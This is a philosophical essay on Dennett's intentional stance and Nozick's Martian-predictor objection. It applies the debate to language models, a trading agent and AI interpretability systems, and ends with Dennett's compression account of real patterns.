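# Dennett's Martian predictors and whether a superhuman interpreter would attribute beliefs to AI systems

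## Three ways to predict a system, and Nozick's objection

Dennett's Martians are imaginary beings who know so much physics, and calculate so fast, that they can predict everything a human being will do without ever supposing that human beings think or want anything. The American philosopher Robert Nozick put the case to his compatriot Daniel Dennett as an objection, and Dennett published it with a reply in 1981. Dennett held that having beliefs comes down to being predictable as a creature that has them. Nozick asked what happens to that view if someone can predict people perfectly well in another way. The question now arises for AI systems, both because people disagree about whether such systems have beliefs and because a sufficiently capable AI system might itself be such a predictor.

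In philosophy, to believe something is to "take something to be the case or regard it as true" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). Most of what anyone believes in this sense, such as that she has a head or that the mug is on the desk, never comes up for reflection. The majority view is that a believer has some inner representation of the fact. Interpretationism instead holds that to have beliefs is to be a system that an observer can interpret well as having them. Its best-known defenders are Dennett and Donald Davidson. *Interpretivism and norms* (Curry, 2020) calls the same family of views interpretivism.

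### The three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts the system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this on a small scale when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The French mathematician Laplace imagined a being, now called Laplace's demon, that could do it for the entire universe.

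Someone taking the design stance ignores most of the physics and assumes that the system has a certain design and will work accordingly. Almost anyone can glance at an alarm clock's dial and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring, a battery or sunlight drives it. The prediction holds only as long as the clock works. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, one can no longer predict its behavior from its design and has to go back to physics.

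To take the intentional stance is to predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett had introduced this idea ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess-playing computer. A person playing against it could in principle trace the energy of each input through every component until the machine printed its move, which Dennett thought a pointless and herculean labor. She could instead follow the program's instructions step by step, but Dennett wrote that the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. She can still look at the board and ask which move would be best for the machine, given the rules, the goal of winning and what the machine has registered about the position. One can switch between the stances without inconsistency. The opponent treats the computer as a rational player,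 the programmer who wants to improve it thinks about its design, and the repairman thinks about its wiring.

To use the intentional strategy, a predictor first decides to treat the system as rational. She then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation. Dennett's working rule is to assume that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Next she works out which desires it ought to have, starting with basic ones such as food, comfort and survival, and then adding desires for whatever it believes will help satisfy them. Finally, she predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett's simplest case is a mouse that can see a cat waiting on its left and cheese on its right. The mouse believes that both are there and wants to eat and avoid danger, so it will go right.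 The predictor can work this out without knowing anything about the mouse's brain or any training it has had.

The predictor needs a special explanation to attribute a false belief. A man may believe that there is a snake on the barstool, but he also seems to see one, and he has many true beliefs about bars and stools. The predictor similarly begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her estimate when predictions fail. Her predictions are often coarse. She cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but she may well be able to predict that he will side with the unions against his party. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so she can rule out most moves even when she cannot predict which one the player will choose.

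### Being a believer: the lectern and the thermostat

In 1971 Dennett said that his definition of intentional systems did not make them real believers. It meant only that one could predict their behavior by ascribing beliefs to them, and the predictions would be the same whether one called these "beliefs" or something more guarded. By 1981, however, he held that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by the intentional strategy is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. On this view, to believe a particular thing is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

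McGregor and Chrisley, in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, object that Dennett's account is circular because it explains the intentional stance in terms of belief and belief in terms of the stance. The objection seems fair if one wants to reduce belief to something more basic. It matters less here, because Nozick and Dennett both know how to use the stance and disagree about what its success shows.

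A more pressing worry is that the definition makes everything an intentional system. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. We could suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett's answer in 1981 was that the strategy gives us no predictive power over the lectern that we did not already have. We knew that it would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and some computers, by contrast, the intentional strategy is often the only practical one. He returned to the case in *Get Real* (1994), a long reply to his critics, and there he also explained the word "voluminously". A single successful prediction counts for almost nothing. What matters is that we can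 generate as many different predictions about a person as we like, on the spot, and that the great majority do far better than chance. The lectern supplies one prediction, that it will not move. (One could pad this out to "it will not move at noon", "it will not move at one o'clock" and so on, so the test does need some standard for when two predictions are really different.)

The thermostat is a harder case because it does something. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett gives the intentional account of its behavior, on which the device noticed at noon that the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and closed the switch because it thought this would raise the temperature. Dennett grants a simple thermostat about half a dozen beliefs of this kind but holds that they have little content, since the device has no concept of heat. The same mechanism, attached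 to other instruments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most one can say is that it "believes" that some A is too F. If the thermostat also had an eye for spotting shivering occupants, knew enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and could buy its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs the mechanism could do without being rebuilt. It would also become more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about this room. Dennett sees no single point in this progression at which belief begins, and he thinks even the simple thermostat passes his test, though barely.

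Bennett would use what he calls the unity condition to decide when to attribute beliefs. According to *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, belief talk is not justified where one simple mechanism accounts for the whole pattern of behavior, but it is appropriate where thousands of different mechanisms produce the pattern. That would exclude the simple thermostat, with many intermediate cases between it and an animal that looks for food in a hundred ways. We can talk about what the thermostat wants, but an engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing by doing so.

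### Nozick's objection

Nozick objected by putting people in the thermostat's place. He imagined Martians so intelligent that we are to them what thermostats are to clever engineers. Where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they see clouds of subatomic particles. From the particles, they can calculate days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. They don't need the intentional stance, or even the design stance, to make these predictions.

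1. A system has beliefs only if the intentional strategy gives an observer predictive power that she could not get by other means.
2. The Martians can predict everything people do, in full detail, from physics alone.
3. So the intentional strategy gives the Martians no predictive power over people that they lack.
4. So, from the Martians' point of view, people are not believers, any more than a thermostat is one from an engineer's.
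5. Human observers have no other workable way to predict people, so from their point of view people are believers.
6. Therefore people are believers only relative to observers who share human limits.

Premise 2 is true by stipulation, and few would dispute what premise 5 says about human abilities. The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which Dennett cannot simply reject, because he used something very close to it to deny that the lectern has beliefs. Later writers give interpretationism a similar condition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), for example, describes interpretationists as holding that a system has beliefs only if attributing beliefs to it lets us explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact would. If "better" means better for whoever is doing the explaining, the conclusion follows.

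Dennett's own earlier wording invites that answer. His first point about intentional systems, in 1971, was that a thing is one "only in relation to the strategies" of whoever wants to explain or predict what it does. This did little harm as long as he distinguished being an intentional system from really having beliefs. Once he identified the two, having beliefs became relative in whatever way being an intentional system was.

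Nozick asked whether it would not be intolerable if the same creature were a believer for one observer and "not a believer at all" for another, cleverer one. He complained that this would sort believers from non-believers on variable and parochial grounds, since a person would gain or lose the status of a believer as her observers' skill changed, even if nothing changed in her. *True Believers* opens with two views of belief. On one, whether somebody has a belief is a plain fact about her, like whether she has a virus. On the other, it is like whether she has style or talent, which seems to depend on what you are interested in. Dennett hoped to show that belief is as objective as the virus, even though only somebody who adopts the intentional strategy can discern it. If Nozick is right, belief is not objective in that way, and the paper's main thesis fails.

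Dennett first replies that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed if adopted is an objective fact, the same for Martians as for us. This seems right but isn't enough, because the stance would also succeed with the lectern, and that is just as objective. Dennett therefore has to say what kind of success makes something a believer, without appealing to what any particular observer finds useful. One candidate is the number of successful predictions. His fuller reply is that the Martians would miss a real pattern in human behavior.

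### Language models and the superhuman interpreter

The AI systems at issue today are mostly language models, or programs built around them. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetical units, that takes in text and continues it. Training on an enormous body of text adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The numbers the network computes from a given input are called activations, and they change with the input. On each pass, the network gives a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

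All three stances apply to such a system. One could take the physical stance and follow the currents in the chips. Engineers know the network's layout and how they trained it, but they did not choose the weights one by one, so the design stance helps them less than it helped the author of an early chess program. Users mostly take the intentional stance, asking what the model knows and what it is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a working definition along Dennett's lines, on which a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by supposing that it does. It also warns that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe. *AI Wellbeing* goes further and argues that language agents, which are language models set up to act as well as talk, have beliefs on every viable interpretationist theory. But as *The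 Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, no theory of belief is universally accepted, and ascribing beliefs to artificial agents remains controversial.

Whether a superhuman interpreter would ascribe them depends partly on what one means by a superhuman interpreter. Nozick's Martians are exact predictors: like Laplace's demon, they can compute every detail of a system's behavior without belief talk. For human beings this is fantasy. For a language model it is much less so, because anyone who has the weights, the input and the random numbers that the program uses to pick words can run the computation and, small hardware differences aside, get the same output word for word. (Whether running a copy of something counts as predicting it is a fair question.)

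A bounded interpreter has limited time, memory and data, even if it far surpasses people. It cannot calculate everything, so premise 2 is false of it, and it needs shortcuts, as a human chess player does. It might attribute beliefs and desires to the system it is predicting, or it might use a shortcut no human has thought of.

People already use AI systems to predict, explain or describe other AI systems. These artificial interpreters are bounded too, and superhuman at most in some respects, such as how fast they can read. They have also learned largely from human writing, so if one reports that another model "believes" something, it may only be repeating the way people talk. The report is therefore weak evidence that a superior intelligence would describe the model in terms of beliefs.

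There are four main answers to Nozick's question. Dennett answers that the beliefs are there for everyone, and that a Martian who fails to see them has missed something real. The observer-relative answer accepts Nozick's conclusion and ties belief to the predictor's limits. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a somewhat similar remark in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), that intentional concepts are "meaningful only in approximate theories". On the replacement answer, a superior interpreter would describe people and machines in a better vocabulary and give up the concept of belief, much as chemists gave up phlogiston. On the human-standard answer, what someone believes depends on the verdict of an idealized human judge, so it doesn't matter what the Martians would say.

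## Dennett's answer: the Martians would miss something real

In a few pages of *True Believers*, Dennett gives three arguments in reply to Nozick. He argues that the Martians might fail to see which actions could substitute for one another, that a human's success at prediction would baffle them, and that they could not lack the concept of belief anyway, because they would need to apply it to themselves. These arguments support different conclusions, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

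### The stockbroker

Suppose a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. Dennett objects that they may still not see that indefinitely many other movements, by this broker or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. He compares them to someone who doesn't understand what an internal combustion engine is because they don't realize that a variety of devices would fit the spark plug's socket and do the same job. Society has sockets too, and any of the countless ways of ordering 500 shares will fit this one. It also has "pivot points", where what people do next depends on whether they hold a particular belief and not on the endless other ways in which they may be alike or different.

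All of this begins with an "if". The Martians miss something if they do not see that other movements would have served, and nothing in Nozick's story implies that they don't. A being that can compute what will happen can presumably also compute what would have happened. Let the Martian change the broker's finger movements a little, run the physics forward and look at the closing Dow Jones average. Then let it try again with a colleague placing the order. It will find a huge set of variations that make no difference to the tape, and others, such as an order for 50,000 shares, that do. It would then know, case by case, what Dennett thinks it might miss. (It would need some standard for "no difference", because every variation moves some air molecules. But Nozick's Martians already predict ink marks, so they can already ignore a good deal.)

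A story about two machines in Dennett's *Two Black Boxes* (1992) helps show what such a Martian would still lack. A copper wire joins two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Over billions of trials, with almost no exceptions, pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green light flash. Yet each press sends a string of 10,000 ones and zeros down the wire, and the same string almost never occurs twice. Scientists open the boxes, find an ordinary computer in each, and trace every step from button to light. They also feed box B a few billion random variations on the strings, and nearly all of these turn on the amber light. They can explain each case completely, but they cannot tell which light a new string will turn on without running it through box B or simulating the box.

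Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes explain how they work. Each box contains a large store of facts and a program that draws inferences from them. Button *a* makes box A send an English sentence that it "believes", and button *b* makes it send one that it takes to be false. Box B checks what it receives against its own store. Red strings are roughly short English sentences that box B "believes", so anyone can now produce a red string by encoding "Houses are bigger than peanuts".

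The scientists had exact traces of the actual cases and tests of many counterfactual ones, and they still missed the regularity. However, they tried only a few billion of the roughly 10^3,010 strings of that length. A Martian without such limits could run them all and list every red one. Dennett half concedes this when he grants that some "utterly inscrutable" property of the ones and zeros must pick out the red strings. He claims that nobody could state that property compactly or use it to compose new examples. So an exact predictor that also computes counterfactual cases need not miss any fact about which string does what, though it may lack a short description of what the red strings have in common. Whether that is a loss to a being that doesn't need short descriptions depends on whether compression is the right test of a real pattern.

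One could reply that the Martian lacks an explanation even if it has all the facts. Hilary Putnam made this kind of argument about a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that goes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. He held that the sizes and shapes explain this, while a long story about molecules does not. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, answers that there is "a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all". The peg's color would explain nothing, since it plays no part in causing the result. The molecules do play a part, so an account of them does explain it, in more detail than most people want. By the same reasoning, the Martian's account of fingers and telephone wires explains why the tape shows what it does.

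Sober seems right about any single order. His point is weaker against the claim that the Martian misses a generalization about orders, and Bennett thinks Dennett should rest his case there, on the unity condition. People often explain an animal's behavior by its wants because they don't know the chemistry, but that reason wouldn't apply to the Martians. But grouping the animal's behavior by its wants also supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which no single chemical explanation does. This is a better argument than the stockbroker example alone, though it still depends partly on the observer. Bennett says the grouping justifies belief talk if it "answers to our interests", and the Martians may have different interests.

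### An AI trading agent

Suppose an investment firm runs a trading agent, a language model that can place orders by writing structured commands, known as tool calls, for ordinary software to carry out. The agent reads the morning's news and orders 500 shares of General Motors. An engineer can rerun the network and get the same order, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). She would not learn from this that the agent could have put the number of shares before the company's name, called a different tool, written a short script to place the order, or emailed a human broker. The firm could even have used another developer's model, with entirely different weights and activations, and the exchange would have received the same order.

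The stockbroker argument applies here almost unchanged, but the new case makes it easier to see how little the argument proves about belief. Most of those token sequences amount to one order because the brokerage's software turns each of them into the same record. Somebody could learn this from the design stance, by reading the software's manual. A ten-line program that buys 500 shares whenever the price falls below $40 could place the same kind of order. People could write it in dozens of programming languages, and the brokerage's software would handle its orders just as it handles the agent's, but the program would have no better claim to beliefs than a thermostat. It is a real fact about the market that many different events would have counted as the same order, but we can infer very little from it about whoever placed the order.

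Dennett's pivot points are more useful here. Suppose the agent buys because it has read that General Motors will report high profits. It could have read this in a news story, a spreadsheet or a message in German. It could act on this information by buying shares, canceling a planned sale, raising its forecast or answering a client's question. If a correction to the story would change all of these responses, then "the agent believes that profits are up" captures something that no list of its orders does. If the agent cancels the order after the correction but goes on telling clients that profits are up, the description fits badly. An exact predictor could find out which is true by working out what the agent would do after a correction, but only if it looked beyond the orders.

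### The prediction contest

Dennett next imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, whom he calls the Earthling. Both watch as the telephone rings in Mrs. Gardner's kitchen. Her side of the conversation shows that someone dear to her, presumably Mr. Gardner, is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metallic vehicle with rubber tires will stop in the drive and two humans will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

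The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation. It has to work out, for instance, that the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and so avoid being hit by another vehicle. The Earthling makes his prediction without knowing anything about the intersection. Dennett says that his success would look like magic to anyone without the intentional stance, who couldn't see how he knew that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back in. A plan like the Gardners' can succeed despite all sorts of physical accidents, so someone who understands the plan can ignore most of them.

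An audience member in Oxford objected that if the Martian's physics covers the Earthling too, the Martian will have predicted every sound he makes, including his prediction about the car, so nothing he says will surprise it. Dennett replied in a note that as the Martian wrote down its calculation, the Earthling's prediction would appear word by word, as if on a Ouija board, and would come true. The Martian would still be baffled that a "chunk of mechanism" so cut off from the intersection and the wine shop could produce a true sentence about the car.

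The Earthling's prediction and the car's arrival both trace back to Mr. Gardner, and a Martian that can trace particles can discover this. It can follow the sounds in the kitchen back along the telephone line to him, and follow the car's journey back to him too. It can then compute a case in which Mr. Gardner says he will be late, and see the Earthling's prediction and the car's arrival change together. It can also vary the traffic and find that the car nearly always arrives anyway. This would explain why the Earthling was right and why he did not need to know about the intersection. The Martian would have to think of asking these questions, but it could answer them with the physics it already has.

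McGregor and Chrisley also object that the same bafflement would arise where nobody has any beliefs. For example, a rock might start rolling down a rugged slope with a line painted across it halfway down. The Earthling glances at the slope, sees nothing the rock could get stuck on, and predicts that it will cross the line. The Martian computes the exact path from the shape of the rock and every bump in the ground. If it can only reason forward from one moment to the next, it will find the Earthling's success just as miraculous as in the Gardners' case, since the Earthling knew none of those details. But we would not conclude that the rock wanted to get to the bottom. The contest therefore shows that a predictor that only simulates can miss something, but what it misses may have nothing to do with minds.

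### The ultra-scientist and the blob

The Martian will stay puzzled by the rock unless it can reason from where things will end up as well as from where they start. McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation, and they use it to ask how close somebody could get to the idea of belief using only physical concepts. Their "ultra-scientist" can take only the physical stance. She could neither pass nor fail the Sally–Anne test, in which a doll called Sally leaves her marble in one box, Anne moves it to another while Sally is away, and children have to say where Sally will look for it. The ultra-scientist does not understand "look for". If asked which box the Sally object will move toward, she would say that she had not observed it enough to know.

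Somebody gives her a strange blob, one centimeter across. In each trial, a ball bearing rolls down a rugged surface and, within five seconds, drops out of one of two chutes 10 centimeters apart. A line on the floor separates the two sides. Her instruments record which chute the ball came from and the blob's final position and top speed, but not the blob's path. In more than 90 percent of trials, the blob is directly under the correct chute within five seconds.

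She now wants to predict which side of the line the blob will be on after three seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that the line runs midway between the chutes, 5 centimeters from each, and that the blob has never moved faster than 2 centimeters a second. At three seconds it has at most two seconds left, so it must be within 4 centimeters of the chute, and therefore on the chute's side of the line. She has used the end of the path to predict a point in the middle, without knowing anything about how the blob works.

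The same kind of reasoning works with probabilities. McGregor and Chrisley suppose that the ball's release settings predict its chute 99 percent of the time, that the blob finishes under the ball's chute 90 percent of the time, and that the settings favor each chute equally often. The blob then ends up on the side the settings did not favor in at most 11 percent of trials. Even if the settings favored the left chute in all of those trials, the blob would still go left in at least 78 percent of the trials in which the settings favored left.

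The ultra-scientist could in principle predict where the blob ends up from the release settings alone, without using the end point. But the surface is so rugged that the settings leading to the left chute would form an arbitrary-looking list of numbers, and "the blob ends up under the chute that the ball comes from" is far shorter than that list. So far her account includes something like a goal but nothing like a belief. If she reasoned this way about Sally, she would predict that Sally will go to wherever the marble really is.

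The belief-like part comes from a second experiment. The surface now sits inside a lead-lined box that hangs from a few cables in a vacuum chamber and has a front that closes partway through the trial. After the front closes, the ultra-scientist switches on a magnetic field inside the box that diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. Based on her statistics, she would expect the blob to go to chute 2, because it usually finishes where the ball does. But she has good reason to think that no effect of the field can get out of the box, so the blob should move as it would without the field. She therefore predicts that it will head for chute 1, and in the story it does. She worked this out by asking what would bring the blob under the ball in a world with no magnetic field. That imaginary world serves as a false belief, and being under the ball serves as a goal.

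This result partly counts against Dennett and partly supports him. He says that the patterns in human behavior are describable "only from" the intentional stance, but the ultra-scientist reached a simple version of that stance by combining physics with some knowledge of what could affect what. This also means that a physicist who had never heard of beliefs would have good reason to invent something with the same structure, so the structure is probably not just a habit of human thought. McGregor and Chrisley deliberately do not say whether the blob has beliefs. Their argument also applies only where reasoning from the end point is the most practical way to predict, which makes it an argument about bounded interpreters. A Martian who could easily handle the list of release settings would have no such reason to invent the structure.

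With language models, an interpreter can often do without the lead-lined box, because the model receives only its input on a given run. If the exchange suspends trading in General Motors just after the trading agent's last data feed, the interpreter can ask what it would make sense to do if trading were still open, and so predict that the agent will try to buy anyway.

An interpreter that knows every counterfactual case may end up with too many beliefs to attribute. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would behave on any sequence of inputs. She attributes beliefs and a goal to it by describing the environment it supposedly takes itself to be in and a signal that marks success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behavior is optimal in that environment, meaning that no other behavior would give it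 a better chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, because any behavior is optimal in an environment where nothing the system does affects success. In general, a system has many permissible attributions.

The beliefs that the theorist attributes to a system in this framework may also differ from what an outside observer would conclude from the same data. Because only one success is needed, she can treat the system as assuming that it has not succeeded yet, even when it has. McGregor and colleagues also show that a description in terms of beliefs and a goal can completely specify a system's behavior only if the system is deterministic. A language model that picks its words at random is not deterministic unless its random numbers count as inputs. Knowing everything that a system would do is thus not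 enough to tell a believer from a lectern. The theorist needs a further standard for choosing among the permissible descriptions, and one candidate is how much they help her predict.

### Levels of description

In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2018) takes the Martian argument to be about how different levels of scientific description fit together. He begins with an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres gathered into chains, and the chains into snakes. With a plastic bead for a head, a snake swam erratically, picked up loose spheres, and grew longer and faster. One of the physicists, Igor Aranson, joked that it had a very bad temper. He and his colleagues understood the snake's physics completely, which suggests that being cleverer does not stop an observer from taking the intentional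 stance.

His general view is that a lower level of description sets conditions that a higher level has to meet but does not provide the higher level by itself. Temperature is the model case. A complete list of the positions and speeds of the particles in a gas does not include a temperature. Physicists get one by choosing to describe the gas in a certain way and by requiring thermal equilibrium, a kind of stability that is not part of the mechanics of single particles. The snakes are similar patterns, because one could replace any nickel sphere or water molecule with another and still have the same snake. Beim Graben argues that Dennett claims the same about human behavior. The broker's finger movements are like the spheres, and the order for 500 shares is like the snake.

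He also responds to the lectern example. Like any system at equilibrium, the lectern could only desire to stay as it is, and attributing that desire to it predicts almost nothing. A snake, by contrast, takes in energy from the field and gets rid of it as efficiently as it can. It is rational in this thin sense, and we can treat it as if it had beliefs and desires. But a true believer must remain a true believer when observers change places. It must be able to take the intentional stance toward itself. If A can take the stance toward B, B must be able to take it toward A, and if A can take it toward B and B toward C, A must be able to take it toward C.

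The comparison with temperature does not settle the dispute with Nozick, though it helps, because few people think that temperature is merely in the eye of the beholder. beim Graben says that the patterns are objective because they survive the exchange of parts, but he also says that this depends on the observer's ability to match patterns and on which properties the observer finds relevant. Nozick could accept both claims. The test for true believers is also doubtful. It excludes Dennett's mouse, which presumably has no opinion about anyone's beliefs. It seems to exclude us too, if the Martians count as competent observers and decline to take the stance toward us. Two language models that have learned from human writing to describe each other's beliefs might pass it easily.

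In a footnote, beim Graben goes further and argues that nobody could predict complex systems by Laplacean methods, since even Martian super-physicists would have to develop statistical physics and hydrodynamics. He may be right about Wall Street, but he is wrong about the trading agent, because an engineer can rerun the network without any theory of what it is doing.

### Whether the Martians must see themselves as believers

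Dennett noticed a flaw in his own contest. The Martian is betting against the Earthling, so it already treats him as a being who believes his prediction and wants to win. If it sees the pattern in one human being, it is hard to see how it could miss it in the rest. Dennett considered disguising the Earthling as a Martian but decided that the flaw was instructive. He says that beings that observe, theorize, predict and communicate must view themselves as intentional systems, and must view their fellows that way if they want to learn what those fellows know. They can take the physical stance in addition to the intentional stance, but not in place of it. So we may imagine Martians who fail to recognize us as believers, but we "cannot suppose them to lack the requisite concepts". He adds in a note that he cannot see why we would call a being intelligent if it had no use for observing, predicting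 or communicating.

If Dennett is right that the Martians would have the concept of belief, they would understand the question of whether people have beliefs, but they could still answer no. Similarly, most people understand what a ghost is supposed to be but don't think there are any in an empty house. To show that the Martians would be wrong not to apply the concept to us, Dennett also needs the real pattern in the stockbroker example, or something like it.

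A system can also predict things without seeing itself as a predictor. A weather model predicts rain without representing itself as expecting rain. A better reason for a predictor to need the concept of belief is that it communicates, especially with the creatures it is predicting. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligence* points out that it is easy to write a deterministic program that takes in a prediction of whether it will output 0 or 1 and then outputs the other. No Martian could announce a correct prediction to such a program, however much physics it knew, though it could privately compute what the program would do after each announcement. But if a Martian told Wall Street what the Dow Jones would be on Friday, it would have to account for how brokers would react. The obvious way to do this is to think "They will believe it and sell",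 though it is not the only way for an exact predictor.

Whether an artificial interpreter needs belief talk about itself depends mostly on its job. A program that reads a network's activations and outputs an 80 percent chance that the network will refuse a request doesn't need to refer to its own beliefs. An interpreter that has to defend its reports, and withdraw them when they turn out to be wrong, needs some record of what it has concluded and why. Designers can have it keep that record as a set of beliefs. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) provides a vocabulary in which an artificial agent represents its own beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent reads new epidemiological reports and updates its belief about the risk that a disease will spread more widely. This shows that an artificial system can have belief talk about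 itself, but not that it would have needed it if the designers had chosen another vocabulary.

Whether an interpreter attributes beliefs to its peers may depend on whether doing so is worth the effort. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) presents a formal account in which an observer works out what Sam believes about the contents of a bag. Sam might wrongly believe that it contains chocolate, or might have no belief about it at all. The observer could add a second level by considering what Sam thinks about other people's beliefs, but it doesn't, because that would not add enough confidence to be worth the effort. On this reasoning, an exact predictor would stop before the first level, since attributing beliefs would add nothing to its confidence, and this fits poorly with Dennett's word "unavoidable".

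A bounded interpreter gains something from attributing beliefs. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compares two versions of a neural network that predicts which object another agent is heading for, only one of which has a component that represents the agent's beliefs. The difference was largest when the agent could not yet see the object. After training on 15 maps, the version with the belief component was right 58 percent of the time and the other 51 percent. The gain is modest, and the researchers built in the belief component, so the network did not develop it by itself. Still, the gain was largest where one would expect, in cases where the agent's information could differ from the facts.

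Dennett's argument is strongest when an interpreter questions another system to learn what it knows. Even then, the interpreter could treat the answers as instrument readings. We learn the temperature from a thermometer without supposing that it believes anything, and an interpreter could likewise record how often a model's answers on each subject are true. This works as long as the error rate on each subject stays stable. If the model answers differently depending on who is asking, or on what it stands to gain from an answer, the record must also include what the model has registered about the questioner and what it is trying to bring about. The interpreter is then doing much the same thing as someone who attributes beliefs and desires, even if it uses other terms for them.

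Some artificial interpreters already use the word "belief". *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI research system that investigates how other models work and explains part of what it finds as "belief-state reasoning". In one case, a prompt said that a speaker falsely believes hydrogen's atomic number is 3, then asked what the speaker thinks. The model under study gave the true number, 1. When the research system amplified a component it had linked to other people's beliefs, the answer changed to 3. But the beliefs in this example are the speaker's, so an interpreter could describe everything Mechanist found about the component without deciding whether the model itself believes anything about hydrogen.

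## Patterns as compression: the bar code and the chess computer

In 1981 Dennett told Nozick that the Martians would miss a real pattern, but he did not say what makes a pattern real. Under the definition he gave in *Real Patterns* (1991), data contain a real pattern if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete item-by-item list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Dennett wanted to show that beliefs could be real without being objects in the head, as blood vessels or viruses are. He compared them to centers of gravity. The Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but physicists get a good answer by calculating as if it pulled only on a point in the middle. An exact definition alone doesn't make such a point useful. Dennett also defined his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, and he didn't expect any science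 to need it. He hoped to explain why we should take some abstractions seriously by appealing to the shorter descriptions they allow.

### The bar code

Dennett's simplest example is a set of six printed frames, A to F, each made of ten rows of 90 black or white dots. The same program printed all six. It filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which makes five black bars, and then changed some dots at random. The bars are almost perfect in frame D. They are still easy to see in A and C, where a quarter of the dots are wrong, but nobody can see them in F.

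Suppose we want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. We could send one bit (a single 0 or 1) for each dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this the bit map. We could also state the rule for the bars and then list the dots that break it. If we list them by number, each one takes 10 bits. With 1 percent noise there are 9 exceptions, so the list takes 90 bits. But with 25 percent noise there are 225, and the list takes 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map.

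A better code specifies only which set of dots is wrong. There are about 10^21 ways to choose 9 dots out of 900, so specifying one such set takes about 70 bits. In general, specifying the wrong dots takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where p is the noise rate and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). H(p) is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per dot needed to specify whether the dot is wrong.

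| Noise rate | Bits per dot | Bits for all exceptions | Saving, before the cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 730 | 170 |
| one third | 0.92 | 826 | 74 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule also takes some bits. If it takes 50, the description is still shorter than the bit map when a third of the dots are wrong (876 bits), but not when 40 percent are (924 bits). If we print ten times as many dots at 40 percent noise, we still state the rule only once, and the description takes about 8,790 bits, compared with 9,000 for the bit map. So whether there is a pattern can depend on how much data one looks at. Dennett can accept this, because he treats each frame as a window on a much larger body of data. At 50 percent noise, the rule saves no bits, however many dots we print.

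The philosopher Tyler Millhouse made a similar series of checkerboard images with increasing noise. According to Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, each image was 65 kilobytes before compression, and the compressed sizes were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. Dennett's definition has a cutoff, but the amount of pattern in the data is a matter of degree.

Dennett requires a frame's name to belong to a system that could describe any frame, so giving each frame a name and sending only the letter "F" would be cheating. There are 2^900 possible frames, so for most of them the name would be as long as the bit map.

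### Patterns that nobody has found

The clause "whether or not anyone can concoct it" makes the definition useful against Nozick. If we cut the dots of frame B into groups of four and wrote each group as a single character, almost nobody would notice the bars, even though the data and their shortest description would be the same. Dennett says that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we can't, and that these patterns "would be there all along". By the same reasoning, a pattern that the Martians overlook can still be there.

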